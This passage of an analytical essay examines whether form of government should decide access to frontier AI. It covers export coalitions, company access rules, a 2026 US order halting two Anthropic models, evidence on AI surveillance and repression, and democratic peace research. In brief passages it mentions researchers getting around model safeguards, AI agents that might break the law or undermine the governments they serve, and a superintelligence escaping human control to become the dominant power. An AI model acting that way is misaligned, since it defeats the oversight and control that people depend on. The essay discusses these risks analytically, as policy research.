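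In November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) presents competition with China as the background to the agreement. Chinese state media also saw it that way. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), Science and Technology Daily accused the ten of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

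### How the lists compare with V-Dem's classification

The table lists the 18 partners of the Diffusion Framework beside the current members of Pax Silica. It counts the United States in both groups and uses V-Dem's classification for the end of 2025.

| V-Dem classification | Diffusion Framework: the United States and its 18 partners | Pax Silica in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 19: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom, United States | 19: Argentina, Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
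| Electoral autocracies | 0 | 5: El Salvador, India, Kazakhstan, Philippines, Singapore |
| Closed autocracies | 0 | 2: Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| Democracies left out | 68 of 87 | 68 of 87 |

By coincidence, both groups contain 19 democracies and leave out 68. Neither group includes Brazil, Uruguay or any African country, which leaves out democracies such as South Africa, Ghana and Botswana. Pax Silica also lacks eight of the 18 partners the Biden administration trusted most, including France and Canada, though Canada and Taiwan take part as observers.

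The exact figures depend on how one classifies and counts countries. V-Dem is uncertain about borderline countries, so each group could be missing between 55 and 76 democracies. The European Union signed Pax Silica in its own right. Counting all its member states would raise the totals to 38 democracies and eight authoritarian states, with Hungary as the eighth. Of the seven authoritarian members in the table, Freedom House rates only Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE as Not Free.

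Every partner on the Diffusion Framework's list was a democracy, but a rule that favoured all democracies would have added 68 countries. Alliance with the United States fits the list better. Twelve of the 18 partners belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea have their own defence treaties with the United States. A rule that favoured all NATO members would still have added 19 countries. Alliance also doesn't explain why the list included Ireland, which is neutral, or Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States. Both matter to the technology industry, though, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and Ireland hosts large American data centres and an Intel factory.

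Democracy may still have been an unwritten condition. Hungary and Türkiye, NATO members that V-Dem classes as electoral autocracies, were not among the 18. But neither were Poland and Portugal, which are democracies in NATO, so the exclusion of Hungary and Türkiye is weak evidence of such a condition. The Biden administration probably chose close allies and important technology partners whose export controls it trusted, nearly all of which happen to be democracies.

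Form of government explains less about membership in Pax Silica. Democracies are still about three times as likely as authoritarian states to be members (22% against 8%), but more than a quarter of the members are authoritarian. Because one of them is India, about 1.6 billion of the coalition's 2.5 billion people live under governments that V-Dem does not consider democratic. Four of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration are authoritarian, a higher share than among the members. If the United States regarded authoritarian rule as a reason to distrust a government with sensitive technology, one would expect a lower share.

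Sorting countries by alliance also has exceptions. India and Singapore have no defence treaty with the United States, and Kazakhstan belongs to a military alliance led by Russia. Kazakhstan and Singapore have also joined the AI cooperation organisation that China promotes.

Supply-chain position best matches the coalition's early membership. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the coalition as an attempt to draw a political and material perimeter, and calls the Dutch company ASML a bottleneck because it makes the most advanced chip-making machines. In the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, lists what others contribute: memory chips from South Korea, specialty chemicals from Japan, chip design from Israel, minerals from Australia and the Nordic countries, and energy and capital from the Gulf. He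 reports that supporters call it a "coalition of capabilities", which seems roughly accurate.

This explanation becomes weaker as the coalition grows, because almost any country has a port, a mine or a power station that somebody could call part of the AI supply chain. El Salvador's contribution to making chips is hard to see, and its political friendship with the Trump administration may matter more. Some countries are also absent by choice. Before the European Union joined, for example, some of its policymakers worried about losing control over their export rules. So the list of members shows which countries the United States was willing to accept, but a democracy missing from it may not have been rejected.

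Fedasiuk still hopes the coalition will promote liberal values. He expects AI to spread these values when it is "deployed through coalitions of free societies", although he also praises Pax Silica for bringing Israel and Qatar into the same project. He concedes that only some members will want to work on products that resist censorship. The democracies would then form a smaller group inside the coalition, with an agenda that is not in the declaration.

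### What companies have decided

AI companies also make such decisions, and they tend to talk about democracy more freely than governments do. In May 2025 OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres abroad and offer local versions of ChatGPT. The company presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI". The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* quotes OpenAI's definition of the term, under which people can choose how they use and direct AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market.

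OpenAI's definition of democratic AI concerns how people use AI and how the market works. It doesn't require the partner government to be elected, so OpenAI could in principle offer democratic AI in a monarchy. Its first partner was the UAE, where it is helping to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 200 megawatts due in 2026. Norway and the United Kingdom followed later in 2025. As the Preamble describes it, the programme selects partners by requiring US government approval for every partnership and investment by partner countries in American data centres.

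Much depends on whether OpenAI enforces the part of its definition about governments amassing control. According to the Preamble, people working on the Emirati project have described plans to leave "culturally or religiously sensitive" material out of Arabic training data. That could be ordinary adaptation to local taste or censorship. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that serving a government is different from serving the people it governs. OpenAI's definition mentions both governments and people, but its contracts are with governments.

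Anthropic's rule of September 2025 bars companies from using Claude if Chinese owners hold more than 50% of them, directly or indirectly. Anthropic said that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies could use its models to help China's military or to train competing systems. The rule is based on ownership, not nationality, so a Chinese engineer who works for a French company in Paris can still use Claude.

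Anthropic's announcement referred to "authoritarian regions", but the rule does not cover all of them. Anthropic sells its models in the UAE, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in the company in the same month as the rule. A government without independent courts can pressure companies in Abu Dhabi as well as in Shanghai, so the worry about legal compulsion isn't unique to China. China differs in its strength, as Anthropic acknowledges in its wider case for concentrating on it, so the rule depends only partly on form of government.

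Anthropic used a different test for Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills. In April 2026 it released the model through Project Glasswing only to selected partners, chosen mainly because they had important software to protect, so that they could repair it before others had similar tools. An elected government did not entitle a country's companies to the model, so a software maker in Ghana could be left waiting along with one in China. Anthropic reports that one user, the team behind the Firefox web browser, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. It also quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared the situation to sharpening swords while the other side set up a machine gun.

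### The 18-day shutdown of June 2026

The US government applied its broadest test to two of Anthropic's later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June.

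American export law generally defines a foreign person as someone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee. The order therefore treated a nurse in Oslo and an officer in the Chinese army alike, while a Chinese citizen with a US green card did not count as foreign. It dropped the distinctions between allies and rivals and between democracies and authoritarian states, so neither the 18 partners of the Diffusion Framework nor the members of Pax Silica would have had an advantage.

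The order's legality is unclear. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But when someone abroad uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, according to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit on 23 June. Some people also suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Rasser considers that suspicion reasonable, but his argument does not depend on it.

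Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models and could order proportionate remedies, with allies eventually recognising one another's reviews. Amodei also supports letting the government block dangerous models, but only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. He would add safeguards against political favouritism. Under both proposals, the government would first assess how dangerous a model is. Rasser's plan would then give allies some advantage, though an ally need not be a democracy.

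## Do authoritarian governments use AI against their own people more than democracies do?

Democracies and authoritarian states both use AI for surveillance, and by some counts democracies are slightly more likely to use it. But the clearest cases of governments using it to stop protests or persecute a minority at home come from authoritarian states, and there is fairly good evidence that facial recognition has helped Chinese police prevent unrest. This supports the weak form of the first premise, that authoritarian governments will add AI to their existing tools. The strong form, that repression will become far worse, depends largely on AI replacing the people who carry out the repression, and so far there is little evidence of that.

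### Why rulers have needed people to obey

A dictator needs the willing help of police officers, informers, censors and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, describes two ways relying on them restrains a government. If rulers do too much harm to their security forces, or to the population these forces come from, the forces can overthrow them or stand aside while others do. Officers can also refuse particular orders. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) adds that automation would save rulers from having to pay a large force for its support.

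AI could weaken all of these restraints. Amodei argues that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that an authoritarian government with powerful AI would not face such limits. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects that AI agents do not fear prison or feel loyalty, so they might break the law or undermine the government they work for. That is a real risk for a dictator, but it does little to protect protesters. A soldier who refuses to fire on protesters usually does so for a reason that protects them, whereas a malfunctioning drone could still attack them.

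If AI replaces enforcers, police forces that adopt it should hire fewer people, and there should be less unrest where they use it. The strongest evidence would be a case in which machines carried out an order that soldiers or police had refused, but there seems to be no documented case of this. To show that authoritarian rule is the cause, researchers must also compare authoritarian states with democracies that have the same tools.

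### What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition

The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Police and other security agencies signed 28,023 of these contracts with facial recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

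The economists first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy more AI. They compared Chinese prefectures (the level of government below the province) quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter.

Something else, such as an economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists also looked at unrest that depended on the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can determine whether a protest happens on a given day, particularly when people are protesting elsewhere in China, but is unlikely to affect police software purchases in any other way. After this kind of unrest, purchases rose even more, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

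Measuring whether the software works is harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. The economists instead tested whether good protest weather had less effect on unrest in places that already owned more of the software. A one-standard-deviation improvement in protest weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of software, and by 0.69, about a quarter less, in a prefecture with one standard deviation more. The estimate is imprecise, and the data fit anything from almost no reduction to a half. Where police had also bought many surveillance cameras, the reduction was more than half.

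Prefectures that buy a lot of police AI may differ in other ways, such as being better run. But AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not clearly reduce unrest, and neither did cameras alone. Controlling for past police hiring also barely changed the result. A remaining worry is that officials with good surveillance might also be good at keeping protests out of the news. The economists got similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

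The same study also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that AI can replace enforcers. Police forces still depend heavily on people, though, and a smaller force can refuse orders too. But a government that needs fewer officers can choose them more carefully and pay them better.

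The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of its first police contract after local unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for shops and other private customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The economists conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because police data and money improve the software and better software helps the police. But they do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

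### Who buys surveillance AI from abroad?

A companion study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and similar technology between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was close behind with 215. The study divides the 100 largest economies into mature democracies and all others, so the second group includes weak democracies as well as authoritarian states.

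| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|
| With all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| With China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| With the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, partly because they are richer. *World Development Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes authoritarian states and weak democracies as more likely to import surveillance technology. In this data, that is true only relative to their other purchases. After allowing for economic size and distance, both groups were about as likely as mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from a given country, but less likely to buy other advanced technology, such as robots.

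Authoritarian governments and democracies differ much more clearly in whom they buy surveillance AI from and when. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to a weak democracy or authoritarian state than to a comparable mature democracy, while American exports showed no such difference. Weak democracies and authoritarian states were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, but mature democracies did not buy more from China in such years. This suggests that the two groups often want the same technology for different purposes.

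Among weak democracies and authoritarian states, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline more. Beraja and colleagues suggest that these governments were tightening their control in several ways at once, and do not think the technology caused the decline. They note that the same countries also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest. Countries that bought more American surveillance AI during unrest saw a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain. One of the 21 heaviest buyers of Chinese AI during unrest later became a solid democracy, compared with five of the 23 others, but these numbers are too small to prove much.

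### Xinjiang, Moscow and Tehran

The most extensive known use of AI for repression is in Xinjiang, a region in western China and the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes the police system there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines camera footage with people's biometric and medical records, utility use, movements and messages, and with databases of second-hand cars. Some of the cameras feed software meant to recognise Uyghurs by their faces. Officials can also report residents for religious activities, such as donating to a mosque or preaching without permission. The authorities have used the system to pick out Uyghurs for detention and re-education camps.

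Although the platform collects information with advanced image recognition, it selects people for detention with simple rules rather than machine learning. It also still depends on officials to type in reports, police to make arrests and guards to run the camps. Anthropic says technology made repression in Xinjiang possible on a scale that humans alone could not achieve. That is plausible for the monitoring but less so for the detentions, since Stalin's police filled their camps using paper files.

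Moscow introduced a facial recognition system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, according to Sania and colleagues. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before public holidays, before any protest had begun. Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police and security services.

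Iran's experience shows the limits of such technology. After the 2022 protests, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. The cameras may have helped the government, but Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that it survived because its forces and foreign militias shot protesters, possibly more than 30,000 of them.

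Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that AI will always be bad at finding unknown dissidents, because dissidents are rare. If ten people in a city of a million threaten the government, and a system judges 99% of people correctly, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then either ignore most of the alarms or anger thousands of families.

They add that no amount of computing power can change this, which seems too strong. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would raise only about ten false alarms in the same city, and a second model could check each of them. Their other reasons are more convincing. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors. But false alarms restrain only a government that minds punishing innocent people, and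 the authorities in Xinjiang seem to have been willing to detain a great many.

### Democracies have the tools too

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment made the first broad comparison in 2019. He found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including facial recognition in 64. Just over half of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies (Biometric Update, *Carnegie report says facial recognition and AI surveillance spreading faster than thought*). *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) raised the total to 97 countries, 52 of them democracies. The world had roughly equal numbers of democracies and authoritarian states at the time, so the technology was about equally common in both.

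Almost every government that can afford facial recognition now seems to have it. Comparitech's *Facial recognition around the world*, a more recent comparison of 100 countries, found only three with no sign of it, and those three probably lacked the money or technology. Only Belgium and Luxembourg are known to have banned it.

Feldstein's index does not distinguish between lawful and unlawful uses. It would count a city that uses facial recognition to find a missing child under a judge's supervision the same as one that uses it to find everyone who attended a rally. We can therefore infer little about repression from the number of countries that have the technology. It matters more whether the law limits what the police may look for, whether someone outside the police checks how they use the system, and whether people it wrongly flags can complain and win.

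Figures on requests for user data need similar care. Panao's *Compared to authoritarian governments, democracies request user data from Facebook* finds that democracies ask the company for data at a higher rate. But a government that can tap the phone network or arrest someone to search their phone has less need to ask an American company for data, and Facebook does not operate openly in China.

Sania and colleagues compared six systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and found features that enable authoritarian practices in every country. British police, for example, have had wide discretion over their facial recognition vans, and the fraud detection software that Amsterdam tested on welfare applicants wrongly flagged foreigners more often than other applicants. The researchers conclude that a country's form of government does not fully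 explain the risk.

Their evidence can't show that the risk is equal, though. They chose systems with enough public information to study, and they left the features that might prevent abuse for later research. Some of their examples suggest that such features matter. Outside experts evaluated both the British vans and the Dutch software. Amsterdam abandoned the software after audits found bias, making it the only one of the six systems that officials have formally shut down. Nobody outside the government could have forced Xinjiang's police to shut down their system.

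The Israeli case is different because it concerns people in Gaza, who cannot vote in Israel. The Israeli army used a system called Lavender to suggest people as military targets, with an error rate of about 10%. The army says that analysts verify each target, but investigative reports describe analysts who spent 20 seconds checking only that the person was male. Even when people remain in the process, the protection they offer may be lost if they stop exercising judgement once a machine has made a suggestion.

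Countries between democracy and full autocracy may be the most informative. CIVICUS Lens' *Facial recognition* describes how, in 2025, the government of Hungary, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy, effectively banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify participants. Feldstein reports that Indian police have used the technology to track down protesters. In earlier research, he found that governments that restrict political freedoms are more likely to abuse surveillance later. If he is right, the state of a country's courts, press and opposition may be a better warning sign than its camera purchases, and it can change while the country still holds elections.

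### Would denying frontier chips reduce repression?

Most of the systems described above are older than the American chip controls of October 2022. The facial recognition in *AI-tocracy* dates from 2013 to 2019, and the simple rules that select people for detention in Xinjiang need hardly any computing power. In 2022, officials in China's Henan province reportedly stopped bank customers from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red, which required only a database and a phone app. China also makes much of the equipment itself. By 2022, two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, supplied nearly 40% of the world's surveillance cameras. Withholding frontier chips or models would therefore probably do little to reduce existing repression.

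Advocates of denial can reply that they want to prevent something worse. Amodei expects that a powerful model could examine billions of conversations and list the people who disagree with the government, even those who never say so openly. Such a model would replace many informers and analysts, and it might reduce false alarms.

There is little independent evidence on how much language models have added to censorship and policing. Anthropic says that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, but Chinese censors had automatic filters long before language models. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, Chinese rules require human review of politically sensitive functions in generative AI services. The government therefore does not yet seem willing to leave these functions to machines.

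Chip controls would also do little to prevent some uses of language models, such as scanning everything a population writes. If each of China's 1.4 billion people wrote 1,000 words a day, and a small model could read a million words for ten cents, reading everything would cost about $140,000 a day, or $51 million a year, which is very little for a national security budget. A small model would miss irony and coded language and raise many false alarms. Better models that follow each person's messages, movements and contacts for years would need far more computing power, so a chip shortage could limit that kind of surveillance.

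Even then, the government would decide who gets the scarce chips. If it cares most about staying in power, it can give the police the chips they need and leave hospitals, universities and ordinary companies to share the rest. Chip controls would reduce repression only if the shortage were severe enough to affect the police too, or if it slowed the development of better models for everyone in the country.

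Controls on surveillance companies and their suppliers are a more direct response to the first premise. The United States has restricted dealings with some Chinese companies, partly because of abuses in Xinjiang. But such controls have come late. By then, European and American companies had also sold AI surveillance tools to China, and some of these ended up in Xinjiang.

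## Are authoritarian states more dangerous to other countries?

Democracies almost never go to war with each other, which gives a country like Japan some reason to prefer an American lead in AI to a Chinese one. But democracies do fight authoritarian states, and there is little evidence that they treat weak authoritarian countries better than other great powers do. So form of government alone can't support the second premise, that authoritarian states will use AI to dominate other countries. That premise also depends on how particular governments behave and on whether a lead in AI can produce military dominance over countries with nuclear weapons.

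### Is authoritarianism only an internal matter?

In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a 2026 response to Amodei in Current Affairs, Nathan J. Robinson argues that the premise confuses authoritarianism with aggression. He says "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, which doesn't show that it threatens other countries. He would sort states by whether they are aggressive, meaning that they pose threats beyond their borders. He suspects that Amodei doesn't do this because the United States would look worse than China.

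Robinson's evidence against the United States includes the invasion of Vietnam, the overthrow of foreign governments and meddling in foreign elections. He also cites the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he says displaced more people than any event since the Second World War. His recent examples include killing suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean, seizing the president of Venezuela, seeking regime change in Iran and Cuba, and threatening to take Greenland by force. He says China has no comparable record and has consistently warned against a new cold war.

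Much of this is hard to dispute. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and the United States has fought several. But an internal trait can still affect what a state does abroad. A government without a free press or an opposition can hide a war's casualties and expense, and voters can't remove it if the war goes badly. We can't determine from Robinson's definition whether this makes authoritarian states more aggressive.

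He also leaves out most of what worries China's neighbours. China refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force. Its coast guard has fired water cannon at Philippine ships in the South China Sea, where an international tribunal rejected its broadest claims in 2016. A border clash in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers. None of this is comparable to the invasion of Iraq, but a war over Taiwan could be much worse.

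A better reply to Robinson is that China has had fewer opportunities. The United States spends about three times as much as China on its armed forces and has bases in dozens of countries, so it can intervene in places that China can't easily reach. China's restraint may reflect weakness, in which case AI that made China stronger could end that restraint. But this reply is awkward for Amodei, because if strong states intervene because they can, a larger lead would make the United States more dangerous too.

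Robinson is right that the United States has used force abroad far more often than China. A comparison of two countries can't show whether authoritarian states are more dangerous in general. Russia is authoritarian and invaded Ukraine in 2022, while many democracies have not started a war in living memory. But only the United States and China are close to leading in AI, so their own records should count for more than the averages for democracies and authoritarian states.

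### Are democracies peaceful, or only peaceful towards each other?

The idea that free government leads to peace goes back at least to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1795 that citizens will hesitate to start a war if they must pay for it and fight in it. Political scientists now test two versions of the idea. One is that democracies rarely fight each other, and the other is that democracies are more peaceful towards everyone. The evidence for the first version is much stronger.

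Something other than democracy might explain the peace between democracies, such as wealth, trade or a shared enemy. Researchers can't randomly assign countries to be democracies, so they can never fully rule out a hidden cause. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (Imai and Lo, 2021) calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the peace.

Imai and Lo tested the democratic peace with a method from the debate about smoking. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, a gene that caused both smoking and cancer could explain the whole difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers. Imai and Lo found that a hidden cause could explain the whole democratic peace only if it were 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. They conclude that nobody has identified a confounder nearly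 that strong, and that the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

The comparison with smoking makes the evidence for the democratic peace look stronger than it is, because doctors know how smoke damages lungs, while political scientists still disagree about why democracies don't fight each other. The calculation also doesn't rule out that peace helps democracy survive, in addition to democracy promoting peace.

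In *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003), Sebastian Rosato attacked the usual explanations for why democracies rarely fight each other. One is that democracies resolve disputes abroad as they do at home, through compromise and respect for rights. Rosato pointed out that they fought many colonial wars, and that during the Cold War the United States helped to overthrow elected or partly elected governments in countries such as Iran, Guatemala and Chile. Another is that elected leaders avoid wars that would harm voters because they fear losing office. Rosato argued that dictators who lose wars also tend to lose power, and are much more likely than elected leaders to be exiled, imprisoned or killed. He thought American power after 1945 better explained peace among democracies, since the United States had kept order among its allies.

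In 2005 the American Political Science Review published replies to Sebastian Rosato's critique of democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies rarely fight each other. Branislav Slantchev and colleagues argued that the theory predicts a tendency, so a list of exceptions can't refute it. Michael Doyle, who had helped to revive Kant's version of the theory in the 1980s, argued that elections, liberal principles and trade keep the peace only in combination, so showing that each fails by itself doesn't refute the theory.

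Rosato's own explanation, American protection, also has problems. Imai and Lo calculate that it could account for the whole pattern only if it was about 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs, which is implausible because the United States also protected many dictatorships. The pattern is also older than American dominance. In *The Democratic Peace*, Dafoe, Oneal and Russett responded to a claim that the effect had weakened as democracy spread. After correcting the tests and data, they found that pairs of democracies had become more peaceful as the share of democracies grew after 1816.

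The coups Rosato cites are harder to dismiss than the colonial wars, which mostly show how democracies treat countries that are not democracies. A common reply is that the targeted governments were not secure democracies, and that the United States acted secretly because its own public might have objected. If the second point is right, voters can restrain a government only when they know what it is doing. This matters for AI because cyberattacks and influence campaigns are easier to hide than invasions.

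Surveys offer some direct evidence that voters care whether another country is a democracy. In 2013 Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American respondents about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and told a random half of them that it was a democracy. Support for a military strike was 11 to 13 percentage points lower in that half. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports similar tests in several countries. In Brazil and Germany, with about 3,000 respondents each, describing the target as a democracy also clearly reduced support for force. Some researchers suspect that people picture a "democracy" as a country whose inhabitants resemble them, so part of the effect may be prejudice.

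This evidence would not reassure China's leaders, because it implies that voters are more willing to bomb a country if it is not a democracy.

The claim that democracies are more peaceful in general has much weaker support. Many studies find that democracies get into wars about as often as other states, though some find them slightly more peaceful. Authoritarian states also differ in how often they start conflicts. Weeks found in 2012 that civilian authoritarian governments whose party elites can punish the leader start no more conflicts than democracies, while military governments and those whose leader no one can control start more.

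Her distinction is useful for thinking about China. For decades after Mao, the Communist Party was a fair example of a civilian elite that could restrain its leader. Xi Jinping has since abolished the limit on presidential terms and taken far more power for himself. On Weeks's account, China has probably become more dangerous to its neighbours, though its broad form of government has not changed. V-Dem would call it a closed autocracy in both periods.

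### Who would be safe under a democratic lead?

The democratic peace is a finding about pairs of countries, so its implications differ from country to country. Japan, Germany and Canada are democracies, and history suggests that the United States is very unlikely to attack them. They have no similar reason to be confident about China. For them, the research supports preferring an American lead in AI, although American threats against Greenland, which belongs to democratic Denmark, show that this confidence has limits.

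The same research gives Vietnam, Egypt or Saudi Arabia no such reason to prefer a democratic leader. They are not democracies, so the pattern of peace between democracies doesn't cover a war between one of them and either leading country. Most of the world's people live under governments that V-Dem classes as authoritarian, so the best-established finding in this field doesn't cover their safety under a democratic lead. It also gives the Chinese no reason to think they could safely let the United States become much stronger than they are.

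The AI argument also depends on how states behave when they have overwhelming superiority, which the data hardly cover because most states since 1816 have had rivals that could hurt them. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts often compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb, including the period from 1945 to 1949 when only the United States had one. The American government did not use that monopoly to attack or conquer the Soviet Union. This is encouraging, but it is a single case. For much of the period, the United States also had few bombs and a population that was tired of war, so it may have been unable to do so as well as unwilling.

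The years after 1991 are perhaps a closer parallel, since Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991". With the Soviet Union gone, the United States and its allies used force against Serbia, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, among others. None of these countries had a liberal democratic government, and none could retaliate against American cities. Some of the wars had defensible aims, such as stopping the killing of civilians in Kosovo, but American superiority didn't make the use of force rarer.

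In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam reported that democracies had won 93% of the wars they started, compared with 60% for dictatorships. They argued that elected leaders choose their wars carefully because a defeat would lose them votes. Alexander Downes later disputed the difference after counting draws and reclassifying some countries. But if Reiter and Stam are right, fear of defeat partly explains why democracies show restraint, and a very large AI lead would remove that fear.

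### How could an AI lead become military dominance?

Advocates of a democratic lead can reply that even if authoritarian states have been no more aggressive than democracies so far, a government with AI that could defeat everyone else might behave very differently. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner warns that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, which is critical of racing, calls this kind of power a "decisive strategic advantage" and distinguishes it from nuclear and biological weapons, which nobody expects to guarantee complete world domination.

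In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller, a defence analyst at RAND, suggests that a leading state might gain weapons and cyberattacks that others couldn't resist, defences against even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, or the ability to manipulate its rivals' politics. CNAS (2021), an American defence think tank, emphasised the economic route, comparing AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine and pointing out that countries that industrialised early in the nineteenth century became much more powerful.

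Having a better model is only the start. For the model to produce military dominance, roughly five things have to happen:

1. The leading country's AI does military and scientific research much faster than its rivals' AI can.
2. The country turns the results into working drones, defences or cyber tools, and makes enough of them.
3. These overcome the rivals' defences before the rivals catch up or steal the technology.
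4. They disable the rivals' nuclear weapons, or win without provoking a nuclear response.
5. The AI still obeys the government, and the government decides to use its advantage.

A state's form of government matters mostly in the last step, when someone decides whether to attack. It may also affect production, since an authoritarian government can order its industry to make weapons. But the other steps depend much more on physics, factories and the rival's precautions, which would limit a democracy too.

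Amodei thinks the whole sequence is plausible. He imagines one country's armed forces controlling a data centre full of AI geniuses, and compares a war against that country to "a war between humans and mice". Bauschard quotes him in September 2026 giving two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. The first is that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, which he says American companies are carefully preventing. The second is that even if the Chinese projects kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

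His argument about control has little to do with conquest, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the same essay, he asked American companies to slow down because their own precautions were not keeping up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) puts more weight on the danger of losing control of AI than on either country's ambitions. A superintelligence that escaped human control might become the dominant power, whichever government had built it.

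### Would nuclear weapons still protect a weaker state?

Experts disagree most sharply about the nuclear step. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks AI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, he gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power. Nuclear weapons now make an invasion far too dangerous, because North Korea could destroy cities without first defeating an army.

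Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. He argues that better drones or a larger economy would not change this unless AI also made it possible to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or to stop them all from arriving.

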